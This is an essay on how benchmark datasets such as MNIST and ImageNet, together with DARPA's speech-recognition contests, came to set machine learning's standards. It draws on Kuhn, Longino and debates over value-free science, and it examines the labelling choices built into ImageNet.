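# How a few benchmark datasets set machine learning's standards, and the values those standards carry

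## What a benchmark is and how it can carry values

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers compare machine learning methods by running them on shared tests called benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset that represents the task, and a metric, which is the rule for scoring a program's answers. Researchers then rank the methods by score. Values enter mostly before the ranking, when somebody decides what to test and how to score it, and after it, when a field decides how much the ranking should count.

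### The parts of a benchmark

MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is one of the simplest benchmarks. The task is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in each image. Every image has a label giving the correct answer, and the images are divided into a training set and a test set. A program adjusts itself using the images and labels in the training set. Researchers then run the finished program, called a model, on the test images, which were not used in training, and count how often its answers match the labels. If the test reused the training images, a model could score perfectly by memorising the answers.

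In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) also count a public leaderboard as part of a benchmark. The best score published so far is the "state of the art", and researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats that score. On MNIST, the best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, which would mean 13 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, and researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved.

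The score itself is an average. For a model $f$ and a test set $D$ of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a single answer. On MNIST the penalty is 0 for the right digit and 1 for a wrong one, so accuracy is simply one minus the error. What researchers would like to know is the expected error, the average penalty over the whole population of images from which the test set came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the measured error stand in for the expected one: the test data are independent of the model, the images are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

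When those conditions hold, the comparison between two models is statistically sound. But somebody must first choose the task, the population and $\ell$. The formula works equally well with a penalty of 1 for every mistake or with a penalty that counts some mistakes more heavily. The first treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a bank that reads amounts off cheques would presumably mind a wrong first digit much more than a wrong last one.

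Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. A high MNIST score shows skill at naming single digits, and whether that amounts to reading handwriting depends largely on how one defines reading handwriting. External validity is the degree to which a finding on one dataset holds on different data. Researchers can check it by experiment, for instance by testing whether the method that scores highest on MNIST also scores highest on photographed house numbers.

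### Epistemic and social values

Epistemic values are qualities people prize because they serve knowledge, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. Social values are moral, political or environmental goods, such as privacy, equality or wide access to research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* uses the terms "cognitive" and "contextual" for roughly the same division. A choice is value-laden when evidence alone does not settle it and it favours some values over others.

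Fitting a curve to data is a standard example of a value judgment in science. A complicated curve passes closer to the points than a simple one, but the data do not determine how much accuracy a scientist should give up for simplicity. Most philosophers regard this kind of value judgment as harmless because they take both accuracy and simplicity as signs that a theory is true. They worry more about social values. A choice can also carry values without anyone having them in mind. A researcher who uses plain accuracy out of habit has still adopted a metric that does not reward a model for being cheap to run or for giving reasons that a person can follow.

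### Kuhn on choosing between theories

The idea that scientific standards involve values owes a lot to Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. His 1970s essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new findings. Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria and are right to use them, but that the criteria do not determine which theory to choose, since each is imprecise and they can conflict.

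Thomas Kuhn's example of judging theories by accuracy comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other much more than the ores they come from, and the oxygen theory could not. Since each theory was more accurate in a different area, a chemist choosing between them on accuracy first had to decide where accuracy mattered more. Chemists could disagree about that without breaking any rule of good science.

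Judging simplicity caused similar trouble in astronomy. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the broad features of planetary motion and Ptolemy needed two, so by that count Copernicus had the simpler system. But an astronomer's job was to compute where a planet would be on a given night, and that took about as much work in either system.

Whoever picks a benchmark's dataset and metric decides in advance the area in which accuracy will count, which is the sort of question that divided the chemists. Everyone who then competes on the benchmark accepts that decision, usually without discussing it.

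None of this makes scientific choice arbitrary, and Kuhn complained about critics who read him as reducing it to "mob psychology". Some philosophers think his vocabulary encourages that misreading. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter by the philosopher John Norton, objects that the word "values" suggests criteria that people choose freely, so that two scientists could hold opposite ones and neither be wrong. The warning seems fair, because evidence can bear on whether a criterion is a good guide to the truth. Showing that a standard involves a value judgment does not show that another standard would do as well.

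Kuhn also addressed how a field comes to share its standards. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he argued that a settled science depends on shared commitments to theories, values, instruments and techniques. Central to these are exemplars, admired solutions that later researchers use as models for their own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and provides the standard for judging a proposed solution.

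Because of that last function, a new exemplar can change the standard. Many of Newton's contemporaries faulted his account of gravity because it had bodies acting on each other across empty space with no mechanism in between. Once the theory became the model for others, the objection lost its force. When Coulomb's law of electrical attraction appeared, it too lacked a mechanism, and physicists counted its likeness to Newton's equation in its favour.

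A celebrated result on a benchmark can work much like one of Kuhn's exemplars. The comparison is not exact, because Kuhn thought that scientists judge likeness to an exemplar by trained perception, which no set of rules can replace, whereas a benchmark uses a fixed rule. A fixed rule makes it easier to agree on the verdict, but it may also make it easier to forget that somebody wrote the rule.

### Longino on simplicity

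The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that Kuhn's five criteria, which look politically neutral, are not neutral in some settings. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she compares his list with virtues drawn from feminist writing about science, including novelty, "ontological heterogeneity" (a theory's willingness to treat different kinds of thing as equally basic), usefulness for human needs, and a preference for research that does not require expensive equipment or highly specialized expertise.

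Longino's clearest example is the household in economics. Standard models treat the head of the household as the economic actor and assume that a spouse, children or elderly parents share his interests. This keeps the theory simple because it needs only one kind of actor. It also hides any conflict within the family and, Longino argues, indirectly supports policies that treat such a family as the norm. If a rival model, with several people who want different things, fits the data equally well, an economist could still reject it for being less simple. But that would be a reason to think it false only if simpler theories are more likely to be true, which depends on whether the world is simple. In an earlier version of the argument, *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues* (1995), Longino concludes that in certain contexts the only reasons for preferring one virtue to another are social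 and political.

Longino herself draws some of the argument's limits. She holds that simplicity sometimes serves a political end, so nobody can treat it as neutral everywhere, but not that it always does. Agreement with the data is also the one virtue on both of her lists. This complicates applying her argument to machine learning, because the usual benchmark metric, accuracy, sounds like that shared virtue. But accuracy on a benchmark means agreement with one set of labels on one set of examples, under one penalty rule, and a researcher can accept that models should fit the facts while doubting that these are the facts to fit.

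### The value-free ideal

According to the value-free ideal, an old and respected view of science, scientists should minimize the influence of social values on their reasoning when they gather evidence and decide what to accept. Its defenders do not deny that values guide the choice of research problems or the ways people use the results.

One reason to keep values out of science is that observation cannot settle disputes about values, so a science that let them in could not settle its own disputes by observation. Another is the historical record. Officials in Nazi Germany condemned the theory of relativity because its inventors were Jewish. The Soviet state sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his views on heredity did not suit its ideology, and he died in prison. Less dramatically, sponsors such as tobacco companies have bent research toward their own interests.

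The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments even in the protected part. No evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A drug regulator, for example, has to weigh the deaths from side effects if it wrongly calls a drug safe against the deaths from lack of treatment if it wrongly calls the drug unsafe.

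In an early reply, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, since they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Isaac Levi replied that scientists who join a profession take on its standards, such as the convention of rejecting a hypothesis when a statistical test crosses the 5% threshold, and so make no personal value judgment in applying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that value judgments may still be implicit in how the community sets those standards. Benchmarks can carry values in the same way. A researcher who reports a test score need not weigh privacy against accuracy, because the choice of metric has already settled that trade-off for the whole field.

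Heather Douglas added that values can enter well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. In experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed over which tissue samples were cancerous. A cautious classification carried different risks for the public than a lenient one. Labels in a machine learning dataset can hide the same sort of decision.

Philosophers still disagree about the value-free ideal. Elliott (2025), in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, concludes that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus against it among specialists, but calls that consensus "far from complete" because new defences keep appearing. In one such defence, *Sisyphean Science*, Stegenga and Menon (2023) argue that scientists should act as if science should be value-free, even if a science wholly without values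 would be undesirable. A related dispute is whether an algorithm can be value-free.

Benchmarks fit awkwardly into this debate. Choosing one is partly choosing a research problem, and nearly everyone agrees that values may guide that choice. But it also sets the test by which the field will accept or reject a method, and the ideal is meant to keep values out of that part of research. A defender of the ideal can reply that scoring is a matter of fact once the test is fixed. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the test was chosen or why people defer to it.

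### Three claims that often run together

A disciplinary commitment is an assumption, shared within a field and often unstated, about which problems matter, which methods are promising and what counts as success. Writing on benchmarks and values tends to mix claims about these commitments with claims about what a dataset contains, and the two kinds of claim need different evidence.

The most familiar complaint is that a dataset is biased. If Americans had written every digit in a dataset, a model trained on it might misread the crossed 7 common in continental Europe. An audit can find this kind of fault, and collecting better data can often fix it.

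A benchmark can favour some methods over others even when its data is sound. For example, a test that supplies thousands of labelled examples per digit and scores only accuracy suits methods that need that many examples. A method gets no advantage on this test for being able to learn from ten examples, or for using far less electricity while making slightly more mistakes. Researchers can check for this effect by scoring the same methods with another metric or less training data and seeing whether the ranking changes. The effect may do little harm on its own, because every test favours some methods and a field can use several tests.

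The broadest claim about how benchmarks carry values is that a field's reliance on a benchmark determines its idea of progress. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) makes a claim of this kind about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Testing it requires evidence about what researchers do: which datasets they use, which results they reward, which lines of work they drop, and whether their criteria shifted after a famous success. Auditing the photographs or changing the metric in one laboratory would not be enough. Kuhn held that a science makes steady progress only when its members are strongly committed to shared standards, so reliance on a benchmark is not a fault in itself. A critic also has to show that the particular standard leaves out something the field had reason to want.

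## How accuracy on shared tasks became the main standard

For about thirty years after it began in the 1950s, artificial intelligence research had no agreed test of progress. Scored competitions became the main standard only after an American funding agency adopted them in the late 1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the change through 45 interviews, archives and data on some 90,000 papers, and argues that one epistemic value, predictive accuracy, came to outrank the rest. Other histories and the surviving test documents support most of this account but complicate its story of the first contest.

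### Rival schools without a common test

The founders of the field met at Dartmouth College in 1956 but soon pursued different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems as people do. John McCarthy wanted programs that reasoned by strict logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to come from many limited modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons inspired by the brain. Kuhn's chemists had shared criteria and disagreed about how to apply them, but these schools disagreed about the criteria themselves, including whether a program's resemblance to human thought counted as success.

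Experiments did not help much, because computers were too weak to try the theories on realistic problems. Researchers demonstrated their programs on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi or in simulated worlds of toy blocks. Programs that succeeded there rarely worked on harder problems, because the number of possibilities a rule-following program had to consider grew exponentially.

The main funder, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), did not press for a test either. It gave large grants to a few elite groups under the motto "Fund people, not projects!" Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied partly on the "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" of the researchers presenting it.

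Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) that reviewers in computational linguistics gave high grades to papers from their own school and low grades to the others. The paper also describes a pyramid of promises, in which researchers used each new grant proposal to declare the problems in the last one solved and offer to attack something more ambitious.

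### The funding collapse and the common task framework

In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from facts and if-then rules supplied by human specialists. The programs worked on narrow jobs but failed on cases that no rule covered, and by the end of the decade much of the money had gone.

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that the work yielded no "simple, clear, sure knowledge". American funding for speech recognition stopped for about a decade from the mid-1970s.

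A DARPA manager who wanted to fund speech recognition again therefore needed a way to show a return. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, who in 1985 proposed a competition to build the program that was most accurate on data no entrant had seen. The winner would get the grant, and all entrants had to share their methods. DARPA called this the common task framework, and some researchers called the contests "bake-offs". *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) describes a common task as combining a metric and shared data, as a benchmark does, with an open competition.

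Scored tests existed before DARPA adopted them. Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and says that they "hibernated" through the 1970s. Researchers in information retrieval, who study how to search collections of documents, had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s. Unlike these communities, DARPA could make funding conditional on taking part. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise stress the agency's authority and resources in explaining how the framework became the norm.

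### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Koch and Peterson describe the first contest as a direct match. Charles Wayne, who had recently come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, set a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined.

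The two systems reflected different ideas of how to make progress. The Carnegie Mellon group wrote down what it knew about speech. In DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, the group describes more than 150 rules for how pronunciations vary, including one that lets the last two vowels of "Columbia" run together. BBN used a hidden Markov model, an approach linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". It treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities. BBN's program estimated these probabilities from recordings and then looked for the most probable sequence of words.

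An account by David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory that administered the tests, makes the first match look much less direct. According to his *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988), BBN reported in March 1987 on 100 sentences from four speakers, using a system already trained on those speakers' voices. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers, using a system meant to work for speakers it had not been trained on, which is harder. Both sites also tested their systems on 90 sentences read by three visitors, but BBN adapted its system to each visitor with ten extra sentences.

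The rules were also loose. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, notes that each site could choose its own scoring software and its own grammar, meaning the constraints on which words may follow which. Researchers had fitted some of these grammars to a pool of sentences that included the test sentences. A narrow win was therefore weak evidence that the winning method was better.

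Later rounds were stricter. For the October 1987 round, the Bureau distributed standard scoring software, and the tests for the two kinds of system shared 100 sentences. In June 1988 every site received the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers and had to report results with the same grammar. So the 1988 result deserves much more weight than the first. By then the sides' methods had also begun to overlap, because Carnegie Mellon had reported results in April for Sphinx, a newer system that also used hidden Markov models.

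Church and Hestness give Wayne the credit, but this is uncertain. The workshop proceedings name Commander Sears as the programme manager in March 1987 and mention a "dress rehearsal" that month for a demonstration in October, so Wayne may have taken over a contest that was already under way.

Even counting mistakes took some negotiation. BBN's system treated San Diego as two words and the official word list treated it as one, so a correct answer could score as an error. The sites also had to agree on what to do with words that a program had made up. If a test contains $N$ words and the program replaces $S$ of them, drops $D$ and inserts $I$ extra ones, then

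$$\text{share correct} = \frac{N-S-D}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

A program that gets all eight words of a sentence right but adds two extra words is 100% correct by the first measure and has a 25% error rate by the second. Neither formula accounts for whether a mistake changes the meaning. Koch and Peterson report that people at the time knew the score was crude, but it distinguished between the approaches after years of argument had failed to.

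### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson describe the change as a move from organic to formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, a few reviewers accept a paper, and then the whole field judges its worth by building on it or ignoring it, often over years. Researchers weigh novelty, cost, robustness and other qualities against each other without combining them into a single score. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or very few measures and standardises the test so that everyone gets a clear answer quickly. For example, biologists can take years to judge a theory about a bacterium, but a doctor who wants to treat patients based on that theory needs a trial with a definite result.

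Most sciences use both, and the paper presents the two as ideal types. It describes AI as unusual because formal evaluation took over basic research too, while other fields mostly confine it to applications.

The move also changed who chose the problems. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, remembered meetings in the early 1970s where 20 or 30 researchers discussed science for a few days and helped DARPA plan its next year or two of projects. When proposals needed a military justification, DARPA staff wrote it, and the researchers never saw it. Under the common task framework, DARPA picked the problems, divided them into tasks it thought attainable, and invited industrial laboratories to compete with universities. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again."

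Koch and Peterson say that the field ceded its autonomy. That seems right about the choice of problem, but less so about the design of the test. The contestants had to work on naval commands with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, but they had a good deal of say in how the agency measured success. Pallett discussed draft procedures with BBN, Carnegie Mellon and other sites in the summer of 1986. BBN wrote the sentences used for the test material, and its worries about training data strongly influenced the choice of the four speakers for its own test. Carnegie Mellon asked for sentences that a person could read in under six seconds, and the Bureau left out the longer ones.

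Academic machine learning adopted benchmarks partly on its own. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Benjamin Recht, credits much of this to David Aha, a graduate student who put several datasets online in what became the UCI machine learning repository. Anyone could download a dataset and report a score on it without an agency having to run a contest. The practice spread unevenly. Church and Hestness recall that few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s and nearly all did ten years later, whereas NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, stayed mostly theoretical for much longer.

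### From learning curves to score tables

For a while, machine learning papers commonly reported more than a final score. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. A popular figure was the learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of training examples.

Suppose method A reaches 90% accuracy with 100 training examples and 95% with 10,000, while method B reaches 70% and 97%. Their learning curves cross, showing that A is the better choice when examples are scarce. A table of scores on a benchmark with 10,000 training examples includes only the second figure for each method, so B ranks first. Researchers who are judged by learning curves have a reason to design methods that learn from little data.

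Koch and Peterson report that tables showing only accuracy have largely replaced learning curves. They don't say how many papers used each, so the timing is uncertain, but reporting only accuracy is enough to create the incentive they describe.

Information retrieval researchers faced a similar choice. They judge a search system by precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that it returns. A system that returns more documents usually gains recall and loses precision, so a full description is again a curve. Church and Hestness point out that reducing the curve to a single figure makes it easy to build a leaderboard. Different communities prefer different ways of doing this, but each way requires a decision about how much a missed document matters compared with an irrelevant one.

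### Theories that kept efficiency and simplicity in view

Until about 2012, accuracy was the most important value in machine learning but not the only one, partly because of mathematical theory. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires a program to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule whose error is at most $\varepsilon$, using a reasonable amount of computing time and a reasonable number of examples.

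In the simplest case the program chooses from a finite set $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all its training examples. It then needs at most about

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. With a million candidate rules, a permitted error of 5% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 340. With a million million candidates it is about 610. A researcher working in this framework has to state what a method costs in data and computation as well as how accurate it is.

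Vladimir Vapnik, a Soviet mathematician who moved to Bell Labs in 1990, gave simplicity a similar place. His statistical learning theory bounds the expected error $R(f)$ of a model by its error on the $n$ training examples plus a penalty for the flexibility of the family it comes from. One standard version holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(f) \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

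Here $h$ is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, $h$ is three. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.10 when $h$ is 10 and about 0.63 when $h$ is 1,000. The guarantee is close to worthless when $h$ is 1,000, because random guessing between two labels gives an error of only 0.5. The penalty allows for the possibility that a very flexible model fits its training data by luck.

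This is a better argument for simplicity than the economist's in Longino's example, because it does not assume that the world is simple. But it supports simplicity only as a means to accuracy, so it would lose most of its force if very large models predicted well anyway. That is roughly what happened after a large neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Researchers found that very large networks often predicted better than smaller ones, although the classical bounds did not guarantee this.

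Limited data and computing power also helped protect the other values, because several families of methods scored about equally well and researchers could choose among them on other grounds. Decision trees were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s partly because a person can read the reasons for a decision off the tree. Support vector machines, which separate two classes of data by the widest possible margin, took over in the mid-1990s because they combined good scores with attractive mathematical guarantees.

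### The case for the change

Most obviously, shared tasks made results comparable. Two groups that had trained on the same recordings and counted errors in the same way could no longer both claim to be ahead. Funders could plot the best score each year, which protected them against exaggerated promises and gave them a reason to keep paying. Evaluation also protected researchers. Before Church presented a program for labelling words by part of speech in 1988, people had told him the problem was already solved. He was nervous about raising it again, but the audience welcomed a solution that worked and could stand up to evaluation.

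Shared tests also helped unfashionable methods get taken seriously. Linguists who thought hidden Markov models were dumb engineering could not easily dismiss a lower error rate. In information retrieval, Church and Hestness say, reviewers gave high grades to a paper with good numbers whichever school it came from. This was a considerable improvement for newcomers without a famous supervisor.

The tasks were also easy to enter. DARPA and its partners paid to collect the shared data, and a group could compete without first deciding what intelligence was. Some groups joined without DARPA money because they wanted to be part of the exchange. According to Mark Liberman, a linguist who has often lectured on this history, researchers who had resented official tests twice a year began using the metric to test themselves every hour, keeping the changes that raised the score and dropping the rest.

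The statistician David Donoho makes the broadest case in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He attributes AI's recent rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", a combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. When these are freely available online, a researcher can rerun someone else's experiment, change one thing and see at once whether the score improves. In his view, the common task framework supplied the challenge and the shared data, and the internet later made it easy to share the code.

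In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht describe the split between training and test data as a kind of promise that the learning program will use only the training data to fit its model. As long as people keep this promise, a community can rank its methods without agreeing on a theory of why any of them works.

Church, who helped bring statistical methods back into computational linguistics, has come to think the change went too far. He wrote in 2011 that he and his colleagues had wanted only "a seat at the table", and that the field now had little room for other approaches. He and Hestness still prefer evaluation to the quarrels it replaced, but they warn of "mindless metrics" and of papers that report better numbers with less and less insight.

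It is also unclear why the method works as well as it does. Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Anyone who tests repeatedly on the same data can end up fitting a method to that data, and then the test is no longer independent of the model. Pallett noted in 1987 that heavy reuse of the speech sentences to compare techniques amounted to training on them. Statisticians recommend locking test data away for this reason, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and used it for years.

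## The choices built into a dataset and its score

ImageNet became the benchmark researchers used to measure progress in recognising objects in photographs. Its builders described their work in detail, so outsiders can see what they decided at each stage and what they could have done instead. Hardt and Recht point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that the name covers two things. One is a database that Deng, Dong and colleagues introduced in *ImageNet* (2009). By August 2014 it held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. The other is a contest that ran yearly from 2010 to 2017 and used only 1,000 categories. When researchers report an ImageNet score, they usually mean a score on the contest's categories.

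### One name per photograph

The contest's best-known task was to name an object in a photograph. The organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, wrote in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the goal was to estimate what photographs contain so that people could search for and caption them automatically. Each photograph has exactly one correct label.

Most photographs show more than one thing. One ImageNet picture is officially labelled "computer mouse". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabels part of the dataset, also lists a desk, a keyboard, its space bar, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade. All of these are ImageNet categories, but a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong.

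The organisers gave each image one label because labelling every object in over a million images would have cost too much. The single label also followed from how they collected the images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the organisers first picked a category and then searched the web for pictures of it, so every picture arrived with a label. A photograph found in a search for strawberries was labelled "strawberry" even if it also showed other objects.

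Tsipras and colleagues tested how much this mattered by asking new annotators to label every distinct object in 10,000 images, ten from each class, and to say which object was the main one. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the official label. Models lost more than ten points of accuracy on images with several objects, but nearly all of that loss disappeared when the researchers counted the name of any object in the image as correct.

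Models also did better than chance at guessing which of several objects the official label named, even where people would have picked another. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is much more prominent, but models still tended to answer "pickelhaube". They had probably learned that pictures showing both the helmet and a uniform are usually labelled as the helmet, which helps on ImageNet but might not help anywhere else.

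The one-label rule can also make datasets harder to compare. In 2019 researchers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to make a new test set, ImageNetV2, and found models scored noticeably lower on it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the drop to a difference in how many images in each set have several valid labels.

The organisers also tried other tasks. From 2011 entrants could draw a box around the object they named, and from 2013 they could compete to find every instance of 200 kinds of object. But classification remained the most popular use of the dataset, and a high classification score does not measure whether a model can count the objects in a picture, locate them or tell what is going on.

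### Categories from a dictionary

The builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges these in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a carnivore. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets, and the builders planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each.

WordNet had the advantage of separating the different meanings of a word. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which has one synset for the bird and another for the machine. Using WordNet also spared the builders from inventing and defending their own classification.

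Deng and colleagues could have labeled ImageNet with the words people choose on their own. The ESP game, played online, produced such labels for millions of images by showing two players the same picture and asking them to type the same word. Players mostly settled on everyday terms such as "bird", and seldom on "sparrow" or "vertebrate". Deng and colleagues considered this a weakness and presented ImageNet's more even spread over general and specific terms as an improvement. They were right for a dataset meant to cover the nouns of English, but the spread also made telling similar species apart a large part of what researchers called object recognition.

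A noun also has to name something a camera can show. Deng and colleagues mention "two-year-old horse" as a synset that is by definition hard to illustrate, and "vespertilian bat" as one with too few pictures online. About a fifth of the synsets they had worked on by 2009 had very few images. In *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, Smits and Wevers (2022) compared six well-known vision datasets from 2004 to 2020 and found the same pressures. The builders' choice of categories depended heavily on expected applications and on which pictures they could download, and it favoured things that text can describe unambiguously.

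WordNet's compilers also did not choose its words for labelling photographs, and they included some that nobody should attach to a picture of a stranger. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2022) argues that any dataset built on a source like WordNet inherits that source's limitations and unquestioned assumptions. Her examples include ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners withdrew after she and a colleague criticised it.

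### Pictures from web search

For each synset, the builders searched for its synonyms on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand or so results per query, so they added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten matched the synset, so they collected more than 10,000 candidate images per synset to have enough left after sorting.

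A search for "whippet" mostly returns pictures that somebody took of a whippet and posted online with that description. It is much less likely to return a holiday photograph with a whippet at the edge. For the task of finding every object in a picture, the organisers instead used queries such as "kitchenette", "Australian zoo" and "tiger lion", which return cluttered scenes, and discarded images in which the target object filled more than half the frame. In the classification images, the labelled object takes up 35.8% of the picture on average, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest with 20 classes.

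Smits and Wevers add that relying on Flickr, a photo-sharing site popular in the 2000s, ties a dataset to a particular period. The images in ImageNet's contest set date from 2012 or earlier, and Volkov and colleagues warn that some no longer look like current examples of their class. The builders also did not ask the people in the photographs for permission.

The alternative, taking new photographs, would have been far too slow for a million pictures. Researchers later did this on a small scale for ObjectNet, a test set that deliberately varies the viewpoint, rotation and background of household objects.

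### Labels by vote

The builders hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to remove the wrong pictures. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted some 160 million candidate images between 2008 and 2010. Each worker saw a definition of one synset, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate images, and ticked the images that contained the object. The builders wanted variety, so they encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

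Workers made mistakes and often disagreed, so several of them voted on each image. The builders noticed that some categories needed more votes than others. They had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category and used the results to estimate how likely an image was to be right, given its votes. For "cat", two yes votes and no dissent meant a 97% chance that the image was right. For "Burmese cat", the same two votes meant an 83% chance, and a third yes vote raised it to 90%. For the remaining images in each category, they gathered votes until the estimate passed a fixed threshold.

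This is a clever way to spend a limited budget, but the workers had a narrower task than the models later did. A worker judged whether one proposed label fitted and never saw the other categories, while a model has to choose among 1,000. Non-experts can't tell apart the two dozen kinds of terrier in ImageNet, so if a search engine returned the wrong terrier, workers were likely to accept it. Tsipras and colleagues point out that in such cases the label in effect came from the search engine.

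The method also treats disagreement as an error to average out. When people could not agree on whether a picture showed a given thing, the builders usually left the picture out of the dataset. They could have kept the votes as part of the label, so that the score penalized a model less for mislabeling a picture that people had also disagreed about.

The error rate found in a dataset's labels depends partly on who checks them and what counts as correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, a rate of about 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the labels in the validation set are wrong, even though the organisers had collected both sets in the same way and divided them at random. Volkov and colleagues had trained seven annotators and given them much more time and help. One image labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder,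 a North American snake that a non-expert could hardly tell from the viper. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also rewrote some class definitions, so part of the 12% comes from changing what a label means.

The corrections raise accuracy by at most 1.2% for models trained in the usual way on labelled images, but by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models, which learn from text and images of many kinds. Some of the increase comes from accepting any of several valid labels. The difference between the two groups suggests the original labels gave an advantage to models that had learned ImageNet's conventions, including its mistakes.

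### Who decides what a label means

Volkov and colleagues expected to write reliable guidelines in advance but found that they couldn't. They first asked the annotators to mark every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked, because some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context. They then asked the annotators to mark only objects that stand out on first viewing. Other questions came up in the group chat, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team added new tags to handle these cases consistently.

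Mechanical Turk workers had no such chat. On a crowdsourcing platform, a requester generally has to set the guidelines before the work starts and cannot easily update them when odd cases appear. A worker who thought a category's definition was muddled could only tick the picture or leave it unticked. Hardt and Recht class this labour as "ghost work", a term coined by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri for work hidden from the people who use its results.

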